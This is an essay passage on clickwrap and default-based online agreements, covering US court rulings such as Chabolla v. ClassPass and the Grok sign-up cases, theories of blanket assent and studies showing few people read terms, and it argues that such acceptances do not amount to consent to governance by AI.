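# Clickwrap agreements, accepted defaults and apparent consent to AI authority

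## The argument from many small acceptances to consent to AI rule

A clickwrap agreement is an online contract that a person accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box that says "I agree". It nearly always consists of standard terms, which one side writes and offers unchanged to everyone. Companies also choose defaults, the settings that apply if a person does nothing. People start using AI services largely by accepting such agreements and defaults. Both leave a record of apparent consent, which is conduct that looks like consent whether or not the person understood the offer or could have refused it. Most legal disputes over these records concern subscription fees and the right to sue. A larger question is whether a long enough record could be mistaken for consent to government by AI.

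### One person's year

Dana, an invented user, signs up for a fitness-class service. Three screens in a row each show a button, with a line of small grey text nearby that mentions Terms of Use, and she presses all three buttons. The screens come from a real case, *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on a customer who had signed up this way. The second paragraph of the linked terms sent all disputes to arbitration, a private hearing outside the courts, and waived the customer's right to join a class action.

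In September, Google replaces the assistant on Dana's phone. Shaik (2026), in *When will Gemini fully replace Google Assistant on your Galaxy device?*, reported that Google would start switching users from Google Assistant to Gemini, its newer AI assistant, on September 4, and that they could not switch back afterward. According to Google, Gemini can complete tasks for users, and "Hey Google" will call it up wherever it is available, so Dana will use the same phrase to reach a different system. In most countries, the changeover also includes an automatic check of the call and message history held by the old assistant.

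That month she also upgrades her Mac, on which she had switched off Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Tsai (2026), in *I Said No and Apple Said Yes*, relayed another user's complaint that upgrading to macOS 27 had turned the features back on and removed the off switch. Tsai acknowledged that the user, David Bushell, had mistaken a report that shows users what goes to Apple for an extra feed of data, but stood by the point about the switch. Dormann (2026) described much the same on iPhones with iOS 27, though he found that a restrictions menu under Screen Time could still block some features. These are individual users' reports, but MacRumors' *PSA* (2025) described a precedent, an earlier iPhone update whose welcome screen offered only a "Continue" button, which turned Apple Intelligence on.

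In October, a banner announces new terms for one of Dana's apps. She closes it and keeps using the app. According to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), American courts often treat continued use as "implicit consent" to a service's terms, on the grounds that anyone who objects can stop using the service.

In November Dana lets an AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user, pay her bills. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) told its audience that month that AI can pay bills, move money and make financial decisions for them. PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026) covered one such product, which texts customers of the budgeting app Rocket Money when it finds a saving and then acts on it. Dana may have to look for a bank that allows payments by an agent, because PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported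 that four of the biggest banks in the United States let outside agents look at accounts but not move money on their own.

By the end of the year, Dana has pressed some buttons, installed an update, closed a banner and authorised an agent, but nobody has asked her whether AI systems should govern any part of her life.

### What consent does, and when it works

To consent is to knowingly and freely give someone a permission or right they lacked. *Flawed Consent* quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who says consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". For example, a stranger who goes through Dana's bank statements wrongs her, but a budgeting service that goes through the same pages at her request does not.

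Consent can give more than permission. Someone who lends a neighbour a car permits the neighbour to use it, but someone who consents to be ruled gives the ruler a continuing power to place new duties on her, including duties she may not yet know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) treats both as exercises of a "normative power", an ability to change people's rights and duties by following some recognised procedure. The procedures may look alike from outside even though they hand over very different things.

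For consent to have either effect, the person must have the capacity to give it, which young children and very drunk people lack. She also needs enough information to understand what she is authorising. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competence and free choice are not enough without this understanding. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), says that ignorance of crucial facts may undo consent if the ignorance is not negligent. This qualification matters a good deal online, because a company can reply that Dana had a link to the terms and chose not to open it. It is debatable whether that counts as negligence when the terms run to many pages and nobody else opens them either.

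To consent, a person must also have a real alternative. Simmons rules out consent obtained through coercion, exploitation or unfair bargaining advantage. Standard terms fall short of coercion, but Singh (2022) observes in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that people accept whatever terms a service offers because the terms are complex and the service will not negotiate.

Finally, the person must understand the act as consent. Dana meant to close the banner, but it does not follow that she meant to change her legal position. Philosophers still disagree about whether consent is fundamentally a state of mind or an act of communication, and *Consent* (Dougherty 2021) lists the question as open. Singh points out that if consent is a state of mind, it is hard to see how a private thought gives anyone else permission, and if it is a communication, it is hard to explain what goes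 wrong when someone communicates it by mistake. A company's log contains only the outward act, so it is better evidence of consent if consent is a communication than if it is a state of mind.

Simmons adds a limit on what people can validly agree to. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however well informed and willing the person was. The same objection would apply to consent to be ruled without limits or a way to leave.

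Doctors and legislators have turned these conditions into working rules. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) recounts that medical ethics has required capacity, adequate information and voluntary choice since the 1970s. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and shown by a clear affirmative act. India's data-protection statute goes further in some respects. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, generally requires fresh consent for a new purpose, and voids consent to the extent that it exceeds the law's limits. An update that quietly reversed an earlier "no" would be weak evidence of agreement under either law. But both laws concern personal data, and an ordinary contract can be binding on much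 weaker consent.

Even valid consent covers only certain things under certain conditions. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who records speech for a system that narrates audiobooks. The model trained on those recordings could later produce a political endorsement in the actor's voice. The actor consented to a specific use, which does not include the endorsement.

### Clickwrap, sign-in wrap, browsewrap and default

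American judges sort online agreements by what the user does to accept them. With clickwrap, the user clicks a button or ticks a box to say she agrees. With scrollwrap, a stricter variant, she can't do this until she has scrolled through the whole text.

In a sign-in wrap, the company links to its terms and displays a notice saying that the user accepts them by creating an account or pressing "Continue", a button she would have to press anyway. There is no separate step for agreeing. Dana's fitness sign-up is an example.

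Under a browsewrap, the user supposedly accepts the terms just by visiting a site or using a product. The terms may be behind a link at the bottom of a page, and she may never learn that they exist.

Companies and courts sometimes treat leaving a default alone as a kind of answer, but a default is not an agreement. Some defaults take more work to refuse than others. In *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide for the British consumer group Which?, Morgan explains that a Microsoft 365 user who does not want Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, must untick it separately in Word, Excel and PowerPoint on every device. Recall, a Windows feature that stores snapshots of the user's activity, is off by default, but Morgan warns that users can easily agree to it at set-up without realising what it does.

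The categories overlap. In the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), some customers of a question-and-answer site saw a ticked box beside the words "I agree". The company had ticked it for them, so what looked like clickwrap was a default, and the judges could not tell whether a customer could untick it. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, calls the "-wrap" taxonomy "trash" and wants courts to abandon it. The labels still roughly describe what a person did, but courts decide whether she is bound by applying tests of notice and assent to each screen.

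### Using a service, giving it power, and recognising its authority

Suppose Dana asks an assistant to list her subscriptions. She is using a service and still makes every decision herself. If she then lets an agent cancel the ones she seldom uses, without checking with her, the agent has power over a decision. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) defines power over someone as the ability to significantly affect that person's interests, options, beliefs or desires. He measures it by how deep the effects go, how much of a person's life they cover and how many people are exposed to the same source. Dana's agent scores low on the first two measures, and she can reverse a cancellation or stop using the agent.

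Authority is a right to make decisions that bind others. If the agent had authority over Dana's spending, she would have a duty to accept a cancellation because the agent made it, even if she thought it foolish. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent. For example, a driver ought to keep to 55 miles an hour because a legislature set that limit, and would have a duty to keep to 50 if the legislature had chosen that instead. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* distinguishes this right from *de facto* authority, which a body has when people generally obey it because many of them believe, perhaps mistakenly, that it has the right.

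Power without authority is common. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps on nearly all smartphones would trade privacy against public health. Lazar leaves open whether they weighed the two correctly, but he finds it very hard to accept that two companies, rather than the health authorities of democratic states, had the authority to decide. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes the general point that usefulness is not authorisation, and cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's observation that companies can copy the fair procedures of a court without their authority coming from the consent of the governed. Abiri is writing mainly about whether the public believes power is rightful, but Van Loo's point concerns where the right to hold it would come from.

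Contracts can create authority within limits. A customer who agrees to arbitration agrees in advance to accept a ruling she may dislike. An employee accepts a manager's right to assign work, but not to order anything dangerous or immoral. If people can consent to small authorities like these, it is not absurd to ask whether they could consent to a large one through many small agreements.

### The argument in four premises

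Put as strongly as its materials allow, the case runs as follows.

1. Each acceptance, whether by a click, an untouched default or continued use, is valid consent.
2. Each acceptance hands some decision to an AI system or to the company that operates it.
3. Consents to the parts amount to consent to the whole.
4. Consent to the whole confers authority.

The argument's conclusion is that people have consented to extensive governance by AI, including rule by a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human.

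Courts routinely enforce clickwrap agreements, which gives some support to the premise that the acceptances are valid, but the law's reasons for enforcing a contract may have little to do with whether anyone understood it. The premise that each acceptance hands over a decision is too strong, since Dana's fitness sign-up gave nothing to an AI system. A defender can change "each acceptance" to "many acceptances" without weakening the argument much.

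The argument depends mostly on aggregation, the step from parts to whole. Lazar illustrates the difficulty with a company that shifts each voter's opinion by a fraction of one per cent. The company has almost no power over any single voter, yet in an evenly divided country it may decide the election. A user could knowingly accept her own tiny exposure without ever having considered the combined result. The last premise moves from permissions to a right to rule, which raises an old dispute, running from John Locke to David Hume, over whether staying in a country counts as agreeing to its government.

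Hardly anyone explicitly makes the whole argument. Lazar uses similar wording when he describes systems "whose power over us we have automatically accepted", but he means it as a criticism and denies that the companies concerned have suitable authority. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) describes the same systems as routinely introduced without legislative authorisation, public deliberation or "civic consent".

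The worry is that a company, or a government that relies on one, might someday cite billions of logged acceptances to explain why AI systems make so many binding decisions. Courts have already heard smaller versions of this argument. JustAnswer's customers paid between $1 and $5 to ask an expert a question, then sued over monthly charges of $46 to $60. The company argued that they had agreed to arbitrate on the payment page, but the judges disagreed. ClassPass made a similar argument about Katherine Chabolla some three years after she signed up. In 2025 two of the three appeals judges held that she had never agreed to the terms, while the third found that she had unambiguously assented three times on the same screens.

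## How courts turn a click into a contract

The judges who disagreed about Katherine Chabolla applied the same test, which did not require them to find out what she had read or understood. Under American contract law, agreement depends mainly on outward conduct. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it has still agreed to it, because the landlord can see the signature but not the tenant's thoughts. Courts treat a click on a website much the same way if the page made clear what the click meant.

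### Notice and assent

Suppose Dana never opened the terms of her fitness service, and the company now wants to hold her to them. Under the California law that the Ninth Circuit applied in Chabolla, the company must prove that its page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that Dana then did something that unambiguously showed her assent.

To decide whether a notice was conspicuous, judges ask whether a "reasonably prudent Internet user" would have seen it. They look at the size and colour of the text, its distance from the button and any distracting elements on the page. They also consider the kind of transaction. People who register an account or download an app for regular use should expect terms to apply and look for them, whereas people who start a free trial or buy a single item have less reason to.

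The assent requirement depends largely on wording. The page must tell users which action counts as agreement, as in "By clicking Continue, you agree to the Terms". In the Ninth Circuit, the words "I agree to the Terms" above a button are not enough, because users must guess how the button relates to agreeing. A clickwrap easily meets the requirement because its box or button has no purpose other than to show agreement.

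Lawyers call this standard inquiry notice. The user saw enough to make a careful person look further, so the court treats her as though she had looked. She is bound by terms that the page displayed properly even if she didn't know about them. If she admits she saw the terms, she can't argue that they were hard to find. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* mentions two cases against X and xAI in which users admitted seeing the terms and courts enforced them.

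### From Netscape to ClassPass

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided one of the founding cases, *Specht v. Netscape*, in 2002. Several internet users had downloaded Netscape's free SmartDownload program and later sued the company for allegedly using it to track them. Netscape invoked an arbitration clause in the program's licence, but users could find that licence only by scrolling down past the download button. Judge Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a reasonable user would not have known the licence existed, so clicking the button did not accept it. The same users had clicked "Yes" to a separate licence for Netscape's browser, but the court held that this acceptance did not cover SmartDownload.

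In *Feldman v. Google* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania held Lawrence Feldman, a lawyer, to a clause that required him to sue in Santa Clara, California. Feldman had bought advertising from Google and complained that 20–30% of the clicks he paid for were fraudulent. Before buying, he had clicked to accept Google's terms, which appeared in a window that showed the first few paragraphs and let him scroll down to the rest. He could not have negotiated the terms, but the judge enforced the clause because he had had a fair opportunity to read them, whether or not he did.

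In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), Kevin Nguyen had ordered two discounted tablets from the bookseller's website, which cancelled the order the next day. Every page of the site, including the checkout pages, had a "Terms of Use" link, and under those terms anyone who visited the site had accepted them. The Ninth Circuit held that even a conspicuous link close to a button was not enough if the site never asked visitors to do anything to show agreement. The court also rejected Barnes & Noble's argument based on Nguyen's familiarity with such links on other websites, including his own.

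ClassPass's screens were a closer case. On the first, the notice was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, and Chabolla, who was signing up by email, had no reason to read that far. On the second, the notice began "By signing up you agree", but the only button was labelled "Continue". The third had the words "I agree" above a button labelled "Redeem now", near a question about gift cards, so a customer might have thought she was redeeming a gift card.

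ClassPass argued that anyone who went through the whole sequence would have understood what she was doing. The majority answered that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". The company was in effect asking the judges to combine several doubtful acceptances into a clear one, and they refused even for a single purchase. Judge Jay Bybee, who dissented, thought the three screens together were overwhelming evidence. His view is not unreasonable, since repetition makes a person more likely to notice something, but repetition doesn't help much if she had the same reason to ignore the notice each time.

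Two months later, in *Godun*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on several versions of JustAnswer's payment page. One customer had seen grey text on a grey background. Another had seen text that was more legible but small and too far from the button. The three customers with the ready-ticked box had seen the words "I agree" without any explanation of which action would signal agreement. The court held that none of them had made a contract. The judges added in a footnote that they might have decided differently if JustAnswer had asked those three to tick the box themselves, although doing so would have taught them nothing more about the terms.

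Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the opinion and a separate one criticising the rule he had applied. He argued that traditional contract law lets a court infer agreement from the whole situation, while the Ninth Circuit comes close to demanding "magic words". He preferred the Second Circuit's approach, under which a plain "I agree" can be enough. The Fourth Circuit has also been more lenient. In March 2025 it enforced a sign-in wrap used by the streaming service CuriosityStream, though the notice was arguably less conspicuous than ClassPass's, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives*.

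### The Grok sign-up page

Austin Skaggs, a Californian, created an account with the chatbot Grok in September 2025. He used it to ask about his finances, health and business projects. In May 2026 he sued its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, on behalf of himself and other users, alleging that the company had disclosed private information to third parties. A week later xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, where its terms required users to sue. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on August 13, 2026.

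The sign-up page had a black background and a large white heading, "Create your account". Four buttons below the heading let users sign up with X, email, Apple or Google, followed by a line for people who already had an account and then an empty space. The very bottom of the page had a grey notice that by continuing the user agreed to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy, with the two names underlined in white.

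The company described this as "a prominent banner" directly beneath every button. Freeman pointed out that once a new user chooses one button, the other three are irrelevant to him. Even a new user who chose the lowest button would next come to "Already have an account? Sign in", which didn't apply to him, and would probably stop reading there. The white links barely stood out from the light grey text, and a user couldn't tell from their colour that they were links, because the heading was white too. The only bright colours on the page were in Google's logo.

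xAI had a second argument, which was that Skaggs agreed again whenever he sent Grok a message. The chat page did have a notice to that effect, "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". But the box for typing messages was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, without even an underline to mark the links. All his months of use therefore added nothing. They did help xAI on another point, because Freeman held that somebody who opens an optional account and keeps returning with sensitive questions should expect terms to apply. That did not excuse the company from showing them to him properly.

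A second user won against the company over the same sign-up page on October 22. The plaintiff in *Rose v. SpaceXAI* (the company's new name) had opened a free account in March 2025 by pressing "Sign up with email", the second of the four buttons. He sued over what he called deceptive automatic renewals of SuperGrok, the paid version, and the company sought arbitration. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning at length. As in Skaggs's case, Rose had no reason to keep reading once he had found the button he wanted.

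The court accepted that a faint notice is easier to spot on an uncluttered page. It distinguished the cases the company relied on because those websites had also required users to acknowledge the terms explicitly, although Goldman doubts that the precedents were that decisive. It added that users have a larger area to search on a computer screen than on a phone. Above all, the company let anyone open a Grok account without checking that they knew about the terms, let alone agreed to them.

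Five days after that ruling, the company published new terms under yet another name. According to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), an agreement forms when a person accepts the terms or otherwise accesses, interacts with or uses the platform. Barnes & Noble had tried a similar approach. Such a clause cannot prove that anyone accepted the terms, so a court would still have to examine what the screen showed users.

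### The same user on a better screen

xAI could easily have fixed almost everything that went wrong. According to PPC Land, Rob Freund, a lawyer who advises online sellers, suggested moving the notice up, enlarging it and giving the links a different colour. He added that a compulsory tick box would have avoided the argument over design altogether. In November 2025 a court had already enforced a similar clause against a user of X, in a case where the links were blue and placed between the buttons.

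If Skaggs had ticked such a box and gone straight to his questions, the terms would have bound him, even though he would have known no more about Texas courts than he does in the real case and wanted nothing different. Courts check whether the company gave the user a fair chance to learn of the terms. This is useful because it discourages companies from hiding terms and makes it less unfair to hold people to them. But the check concerns only how the page presents the terms, so the result would be the same for a user who studied every clause and one who read none.

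The closest thing to an experiment is a pair of cases against ClassPass that came out differently. In *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, decided in April 2026, a customer sued over credits she could no longer redeem. She had created an account through Facebook in 2019, bought a subscription a few days later and reactivated it in 2023. Judge William Orrick found the notices clear enough and sent her to arbitration. He distinguished Chabolla's case partly because Blackburn's first screen had "Sign up" in bold at the top, which told her she was signing up for something. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026), a post on Goldman's Technology & Marketing Law Blog, complains that the result seems to have flipped on tiny differences and that the judge relied on what consumers would expect without citing any evidence about them.

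Bybee had predicted this sort of inconsistency in his dissent and expected companies to retreat to clickwrap to be safe. If they do, they will have a record of a separate, deliberate tick from every customer, and courts will have fewer reasons to question it, even if people read no more than before.

### What people agree to when they don't read

Contract scholars have long known that customers skip standard terms, but they disagree about the legal consequences. Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, gave the classic answer in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). In his view, a customer specifically agrees to the general type of transaction and the few terms the parties actually settle, such as the price. She also gives "blanket assent" to the form's other terms, as long as they are not unreasonable or indecent and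 do not undermine the deal she thought she was making.

Chabolla, for example, specifically agreed to pay $39 for a first month of classes. On Llewellyn's view, she might also have given blanket assent to an ordinary rule about cancelling a class at short notice. But her assent would not cover a buried clause that locked her in for two years, because the website had promised that she could "cancel anytime".

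Many people probably don't know what is in the terms, but suppose they are normal and go along with them. This is a kind of consent, but it covers only what they could fairly suppose the terms to be, and it only works if somebody enforces that limit. Boyack, in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms*, argues that most courts now presume that a company's standard terms are the contract, and remove a term only if they find it shockingly unfair. A term can be much worse than a customer would expect and still pass that test.

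Margaret Jane Radin rejected the idea of blanket assent in *Boilerplate* (2013). She argued that calling it consent when a person does not know what is happening debases the idea of consent, which is supposed to justify enforcing contracts. She also objected that companies can replace public rules with private ones that nobody voted on. A legislature may give consumers the right to sue together, for example, and a company can then remove that right for millions of customers with one paragraph.

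*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) quotes Radin's later warning of "mass governance by information that we do not see and cannot manage". The paper examines 86 generative AI tools, all of which had terms. The overwhelming majority allowed the provider, but not the user, to change the terms at any time. A substantial majority required users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction and barred negligence claims. But only 51% required arbitration and 47% prohibited class actions, compared with 66% and 65% in Boyack's broader study of online terms. Radin's worry therefore fits AI services reasonably well, although they require arbitration less often than online businesses in general.

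Part of the worry is how widely these terms apply. Oxford Law Blogs describes a collection of terms from fifty large platforms, which together have more than 25 billion user accounts, about three for every person alive.

With the philosopher and lawyer Robin Bradley Kar, Radin then developed a different approach in *Pseudo-Contract and Shared Meaning Analysis* (2019). The approach starts from the traditional principle that a contract consists of what the parties meant in common. When two people reach an agreement by talking, a court can ask what each would have taken the other to be saying. A long text behind a link, which the company does not expect anyone to read, adds nothing to that common understanding. On this view, the text is a pseudo-contract, and courts should not enforce it as though the customer had agreed to it. Kar and Yu (2025) extend the approach to privacy policies in *The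 Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*.

This would leave Dana's subscription in place. She and the company both understood that she would pay a certain price for classes, so she would still owe the money. But a court would not assume that the arbitration paragraph was part of the deal just because she could have opened it.

Kar and Yu attribute the present state of the law to what Kar and Radin call a "paradigm slip". In their account, each court extends an existing rule in a small, sensible way, perhaps from a signed form to a ticked box, or from terms on the page to terms behind a link. No court decides to abandon the requirement of a shared agreement, but after enough extensions the word "contract" covers text that only one side has ever seen.

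One difficulty with the proposal is that people seldom have identical ideas even about the terms they discuss, so a judge who wants to know what they meant in common must still work it out from outward conduct. Solum (2019), in *Contractual Communication*, builds on Kar and Radin's account of how contracts communicate but questions their division between contract and pseudo-contract. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* raises a practical problem. Even if courts adopted the stricter approach, consumers would have to use their new power, and if left on their own they might well drift back to much the same result. This objection seems right as far as it goes, since a court can't make people study their options even if it stops pretending that they agreed to something.

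### The case for enforcing unread terms

Judge Frank Easterbrook made the best-known judicial defence of standard terms in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case before the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a telephone database from over 3,000 directories. It sold the database on disc to consumers for about $150 and charged businesses more. A licence inside the consumer version's box prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the data over the internet.

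The box carried a notice that there were terms inside, the licence appeared on the screen when the program ran, and a dissatisfied buyer could return the product. Easterbrook held that Zeidenberg had accepted the terms by using the software after having a chance to read them. He observed that people often pay before they see the details, as when they buy insurance or an airline ticket. The restriction on business use also helped households that never read the licence. If businesses could use the cheap version, ProCD would have to raise its price or stop selling to consumers.

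Standard terms are useful well beyond software. Negotiating individually over a $39 package of fitness classes would cost more than the classes. With uniform terms, a company can predict its risks, train its staff once and treat customers alike, and in a competitive market it will have to pass on at least some of the savings. Most people would be annoyed at having to pass a comprehension test before every purchase. If a court struck out the unread terms, it would have to fill the gaps with general law, which customers also hadn't read and couldn't negotiate.

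Standard terms may not simply be a way for powerful companies to exploit people. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that software sellers with market power did not offer significantly worse terms than other sellers. Lemley, a severe critic of modern contract law, cites her finding in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, though he thinks companies may be more aggressive online than they were with the boxed-software licences she studied. Her evidence should still make critics cautious about assuming that a long form is abusive.

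Defenders can also point out that courts do not enforce every term or agreement. Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a judge can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term, usually if both its content and the way the company obtained agreement were objectionable. Judges sometimes reject even a clickwrap on other grounds. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit refused to send tenants to arbitration although they had ticked a box, because the operator of their rent-payment site could rewrite the arbitration clause at any time, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*.

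It is uncertain how much the unconscionability doctrine protects consumers. Lemley cites a study of 364 cases in which unconscionability claims succeeded about 20% of the time when parties argued them to judgment. Courts do still accept some of these claims, but the figure covers only people who litigated to the end, which few would do over a monthly charge of $46. Newman and Sawicki add that an unenforceable term can still deter customers who don't know it is unenforceable, so companies have a reason to leave it in. They want legislators to void the worst terms and penalise companies that use many of them.

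The economic defence is strongest for routine terms in competitive markets, and weakest where a term removes the means of challenging other terms, as a ban on class actions may do for small claims. Its defenders argue that the practice serves people well, so they don't need to claim that customers knew what they were accepting, and Easterbrook's reasoning would hold even if none of them did.

### How European law treats unfair terms

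European Union law relies less on the moment of acceptance. Under the 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a term that the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, however well designed the tick box used to accept it, but the rest of the contract survives if it can stand without that term.

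An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that hinder a consumer from going to court, particularly by forcing disputes into arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. It also lists terms that bind people to conditions they had no real opportunity to learn about beforehand, and terms that let a company change the contract on its own without a valid reason stated in it. Several common clauses in American AI terms would therefore face a challenge in Europe on grounds that an American court might never consider.

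The Court of Justice of the European Union has explained that consumers have this protection because they know less than sellers and accept pre-written terms they can't influence. National judges must therefore examine a term that may be unfair even if the consumer never raises it, and consumer organisations can challenge terms on behalf of the public.

European judges generally do not review the price or the main subject of a contract if the company has stated them in plain language, on the assumption that consumers pay attention to those terms. The result is close to Llewellyn's theory with stricter supervision, because people can consent to the main bargain while public officials review the terms they probably ignored.

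### From a binding contract to a right to rule

A valid contract gives a company the right to hold a person to certain terms, in court if necessary, but it does not prove that she consented in the full sense. When a court enforces a clickwrap agreement against someone who didn't read it, it has found apparent consent, meaning that she had fair notice and acted in a way that looked like agreement. Sometimes the person really did consent, but the court did not need to find that she did.

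Courts still have good reasons to enforce such a contract. The company relied on the click, mass contracting saves money, and a judge can throw out the worst terms. These reasons may well justify making Dana pay a cancellation fee that she never thought about. Anyone defending government by AI in the same way would have to show that it served people well and remained under adequate control, and that argument would depend little on whether people had clicked to accept it.

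Contracts bind because a legal system enforces them, and that system also limits what they may contain. A company that gets its power from contracts therefore remains subject to the courts. It could not use those contracts to gain authority over the courts or the legislature, just as a landlord could not become mayor by putting a clause in every lease.

Blanket assent does not show that a customer agreed to be governed either. It covers the minor terms of a deal whose main point she understands, and in a chatbot subscription, a right to govern her would not be minor. A company could avoid this objection by asking for the right openly, in large type above an empty box. Ticking the box would be much better evidence of consent to that power, though it would still matter whether people could realistically refuse and whether they could later withdraw.

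Judge Freeman decided only where Skaggs could bring his lawsuit. Nobody had asked Skaggs whether Grok should make decisions for him. If xAI had put its notice in blue above the sign-up buttons, he would probably have had to sue in Texas, but he still would not have agreed to give Grok that authority.

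## Why an acceptance says little about what a person wants

When judges examine a sign-up page, they ask what a careful user would have noticed. Researchers who recorded real users' behavior found that hardly anyone reads the terms. Others found that a company can get many more people to agree by redesigning a pop-up, without changing what they are agreeing to.

### How many shoppers open the licence

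The best-known study of whether people read these agreements is *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009). The researchers used clickstream data, a log of every web page a person opens and how long they stay there, to follow 45,091 households for a month and examine their visits to 66 companies that sold software online. They separated likely buyers from people who had come for a manual or to watch an advertisement. Only about 0.1% or 0.2% of the likely buyers opened the licence agreement for at least one second.

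The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covered 90 companies and had much the same result. One or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it. A log of web pages would miss anyone who read the licence later, while installing the program, but it is better evidence than asking people. In an earlier survey of 92 contract-law students at Cornell, 4% of those who bought things online said they generally read the terms.

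The researchers wanted to test a popular argument for leaving standard terms alone. In *ProCD*, Easterbrook wrote that competition among sellers protects consumers. The legal scholar Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde explained in 1979 how this could work even if most buyers never read the terms. If a company can't tell careful shoppers from careless ones, and needs to keep the careful ones, it will offer everyone decent terms. In one of their examples, a third of buyers had to be well informed for this to happen.

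A fifth of one per cent is far below a third. Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a seller to add a term that buyers would like, a promise of maintenance and support. By their estimate, the seller would do better to leave the term out, even if it lost every customer who read the licence. That would probably still be true if ten times as many customers read it.

In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying software licences more prominently made almost no difference to how many people read them. The study tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 online software shops, some of which displayed their licences more prominently than others. The few people who read the terms were just as likely to buy the software when those terms were one-sided. A company that moves its notice above the button, as a lawyer advised xAI to do, may therefore win its next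 case without informing many more of its customers.

### The time that reading would take

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, as the law seemed to expect. The policies of the 75 most popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. They estimated that an average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

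People could save time by skimming. The researchers gave 212 volunteers a policy and asked them to find the company's street address, which was always near the end. This took about six minutes, and skimming policies at that rate would still add up to 154 hours a year.

These figures are rough. Nobody had measured how many sites people visit in a year, so McDonald and Cranor projected the number from weekly and monthly counts. Their conclusion also gives a total of 201 hours, which doesn't match their table. Some sites share a policy, which may make the estimate too high, but it also leaves out the time needed to compare policies, which people would have to do to choose between sites. Even a quarter of the total is more than most people would put up with.

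A newer Australian estimate is far higher. According to CHOICE's *Who has 14 hours to read privacy policies?*, the Consumer Policy Research Centre calculated that an average person would need 14 hours to read the privacy policies they encounter in a single day, which would leave two hours for everything else after eight hours of sleep.

Given these numbers, ignoring the link is probably not usually the kind of negligence that Simmons had in mind. A person is not negligent merely because she doesn't do something that would take up most of her free time. She might be negligent if she ignored the terms of a mortgage, where she has a great deal to lose and only one document to read.

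### Signing away a first-born child

For the experiment in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch wrote terms of service that nobody would want. They asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. A "quick join" option let the students skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them.

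The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required each user to hand over her first-born child as payment. The researchers found that 98% of the students missed these clauses.

No court would enforce the clause about the child, and Llewellyn's blanket assent would not cover it either. The students may also have assumed, correctly, that a website in a university study was harmless. Still, they clicked as readily as people click on ordinary terms, so no one could tell from NameDrop's log whether any of them actually agreed to its conditions.

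Suppose half of a service's users would object to some term if they understood it. If 95% of the objectors click "I agree" anyway, and 99% of the others do, then knowing a user clicked raises the chance that she wouldn't object from 50% to only 51%. The click would be good evidence if objectors usually refused, but they can't refuse over a term they haven't noticed.

The click is fairly good evidence that she wanted the service, since someone who creates a chatbot account presumably wants to use a chatbot. It is not equally good evidence that she wanted everything in the linked terms.

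### What happens when a button moves

Cookie banners provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers can change their design and measure how the rate of agreement changes. The banners ask visitors to allow cookies, small files that websites and advertisers use to recognise people and often to track them. Banners became much more common in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018.

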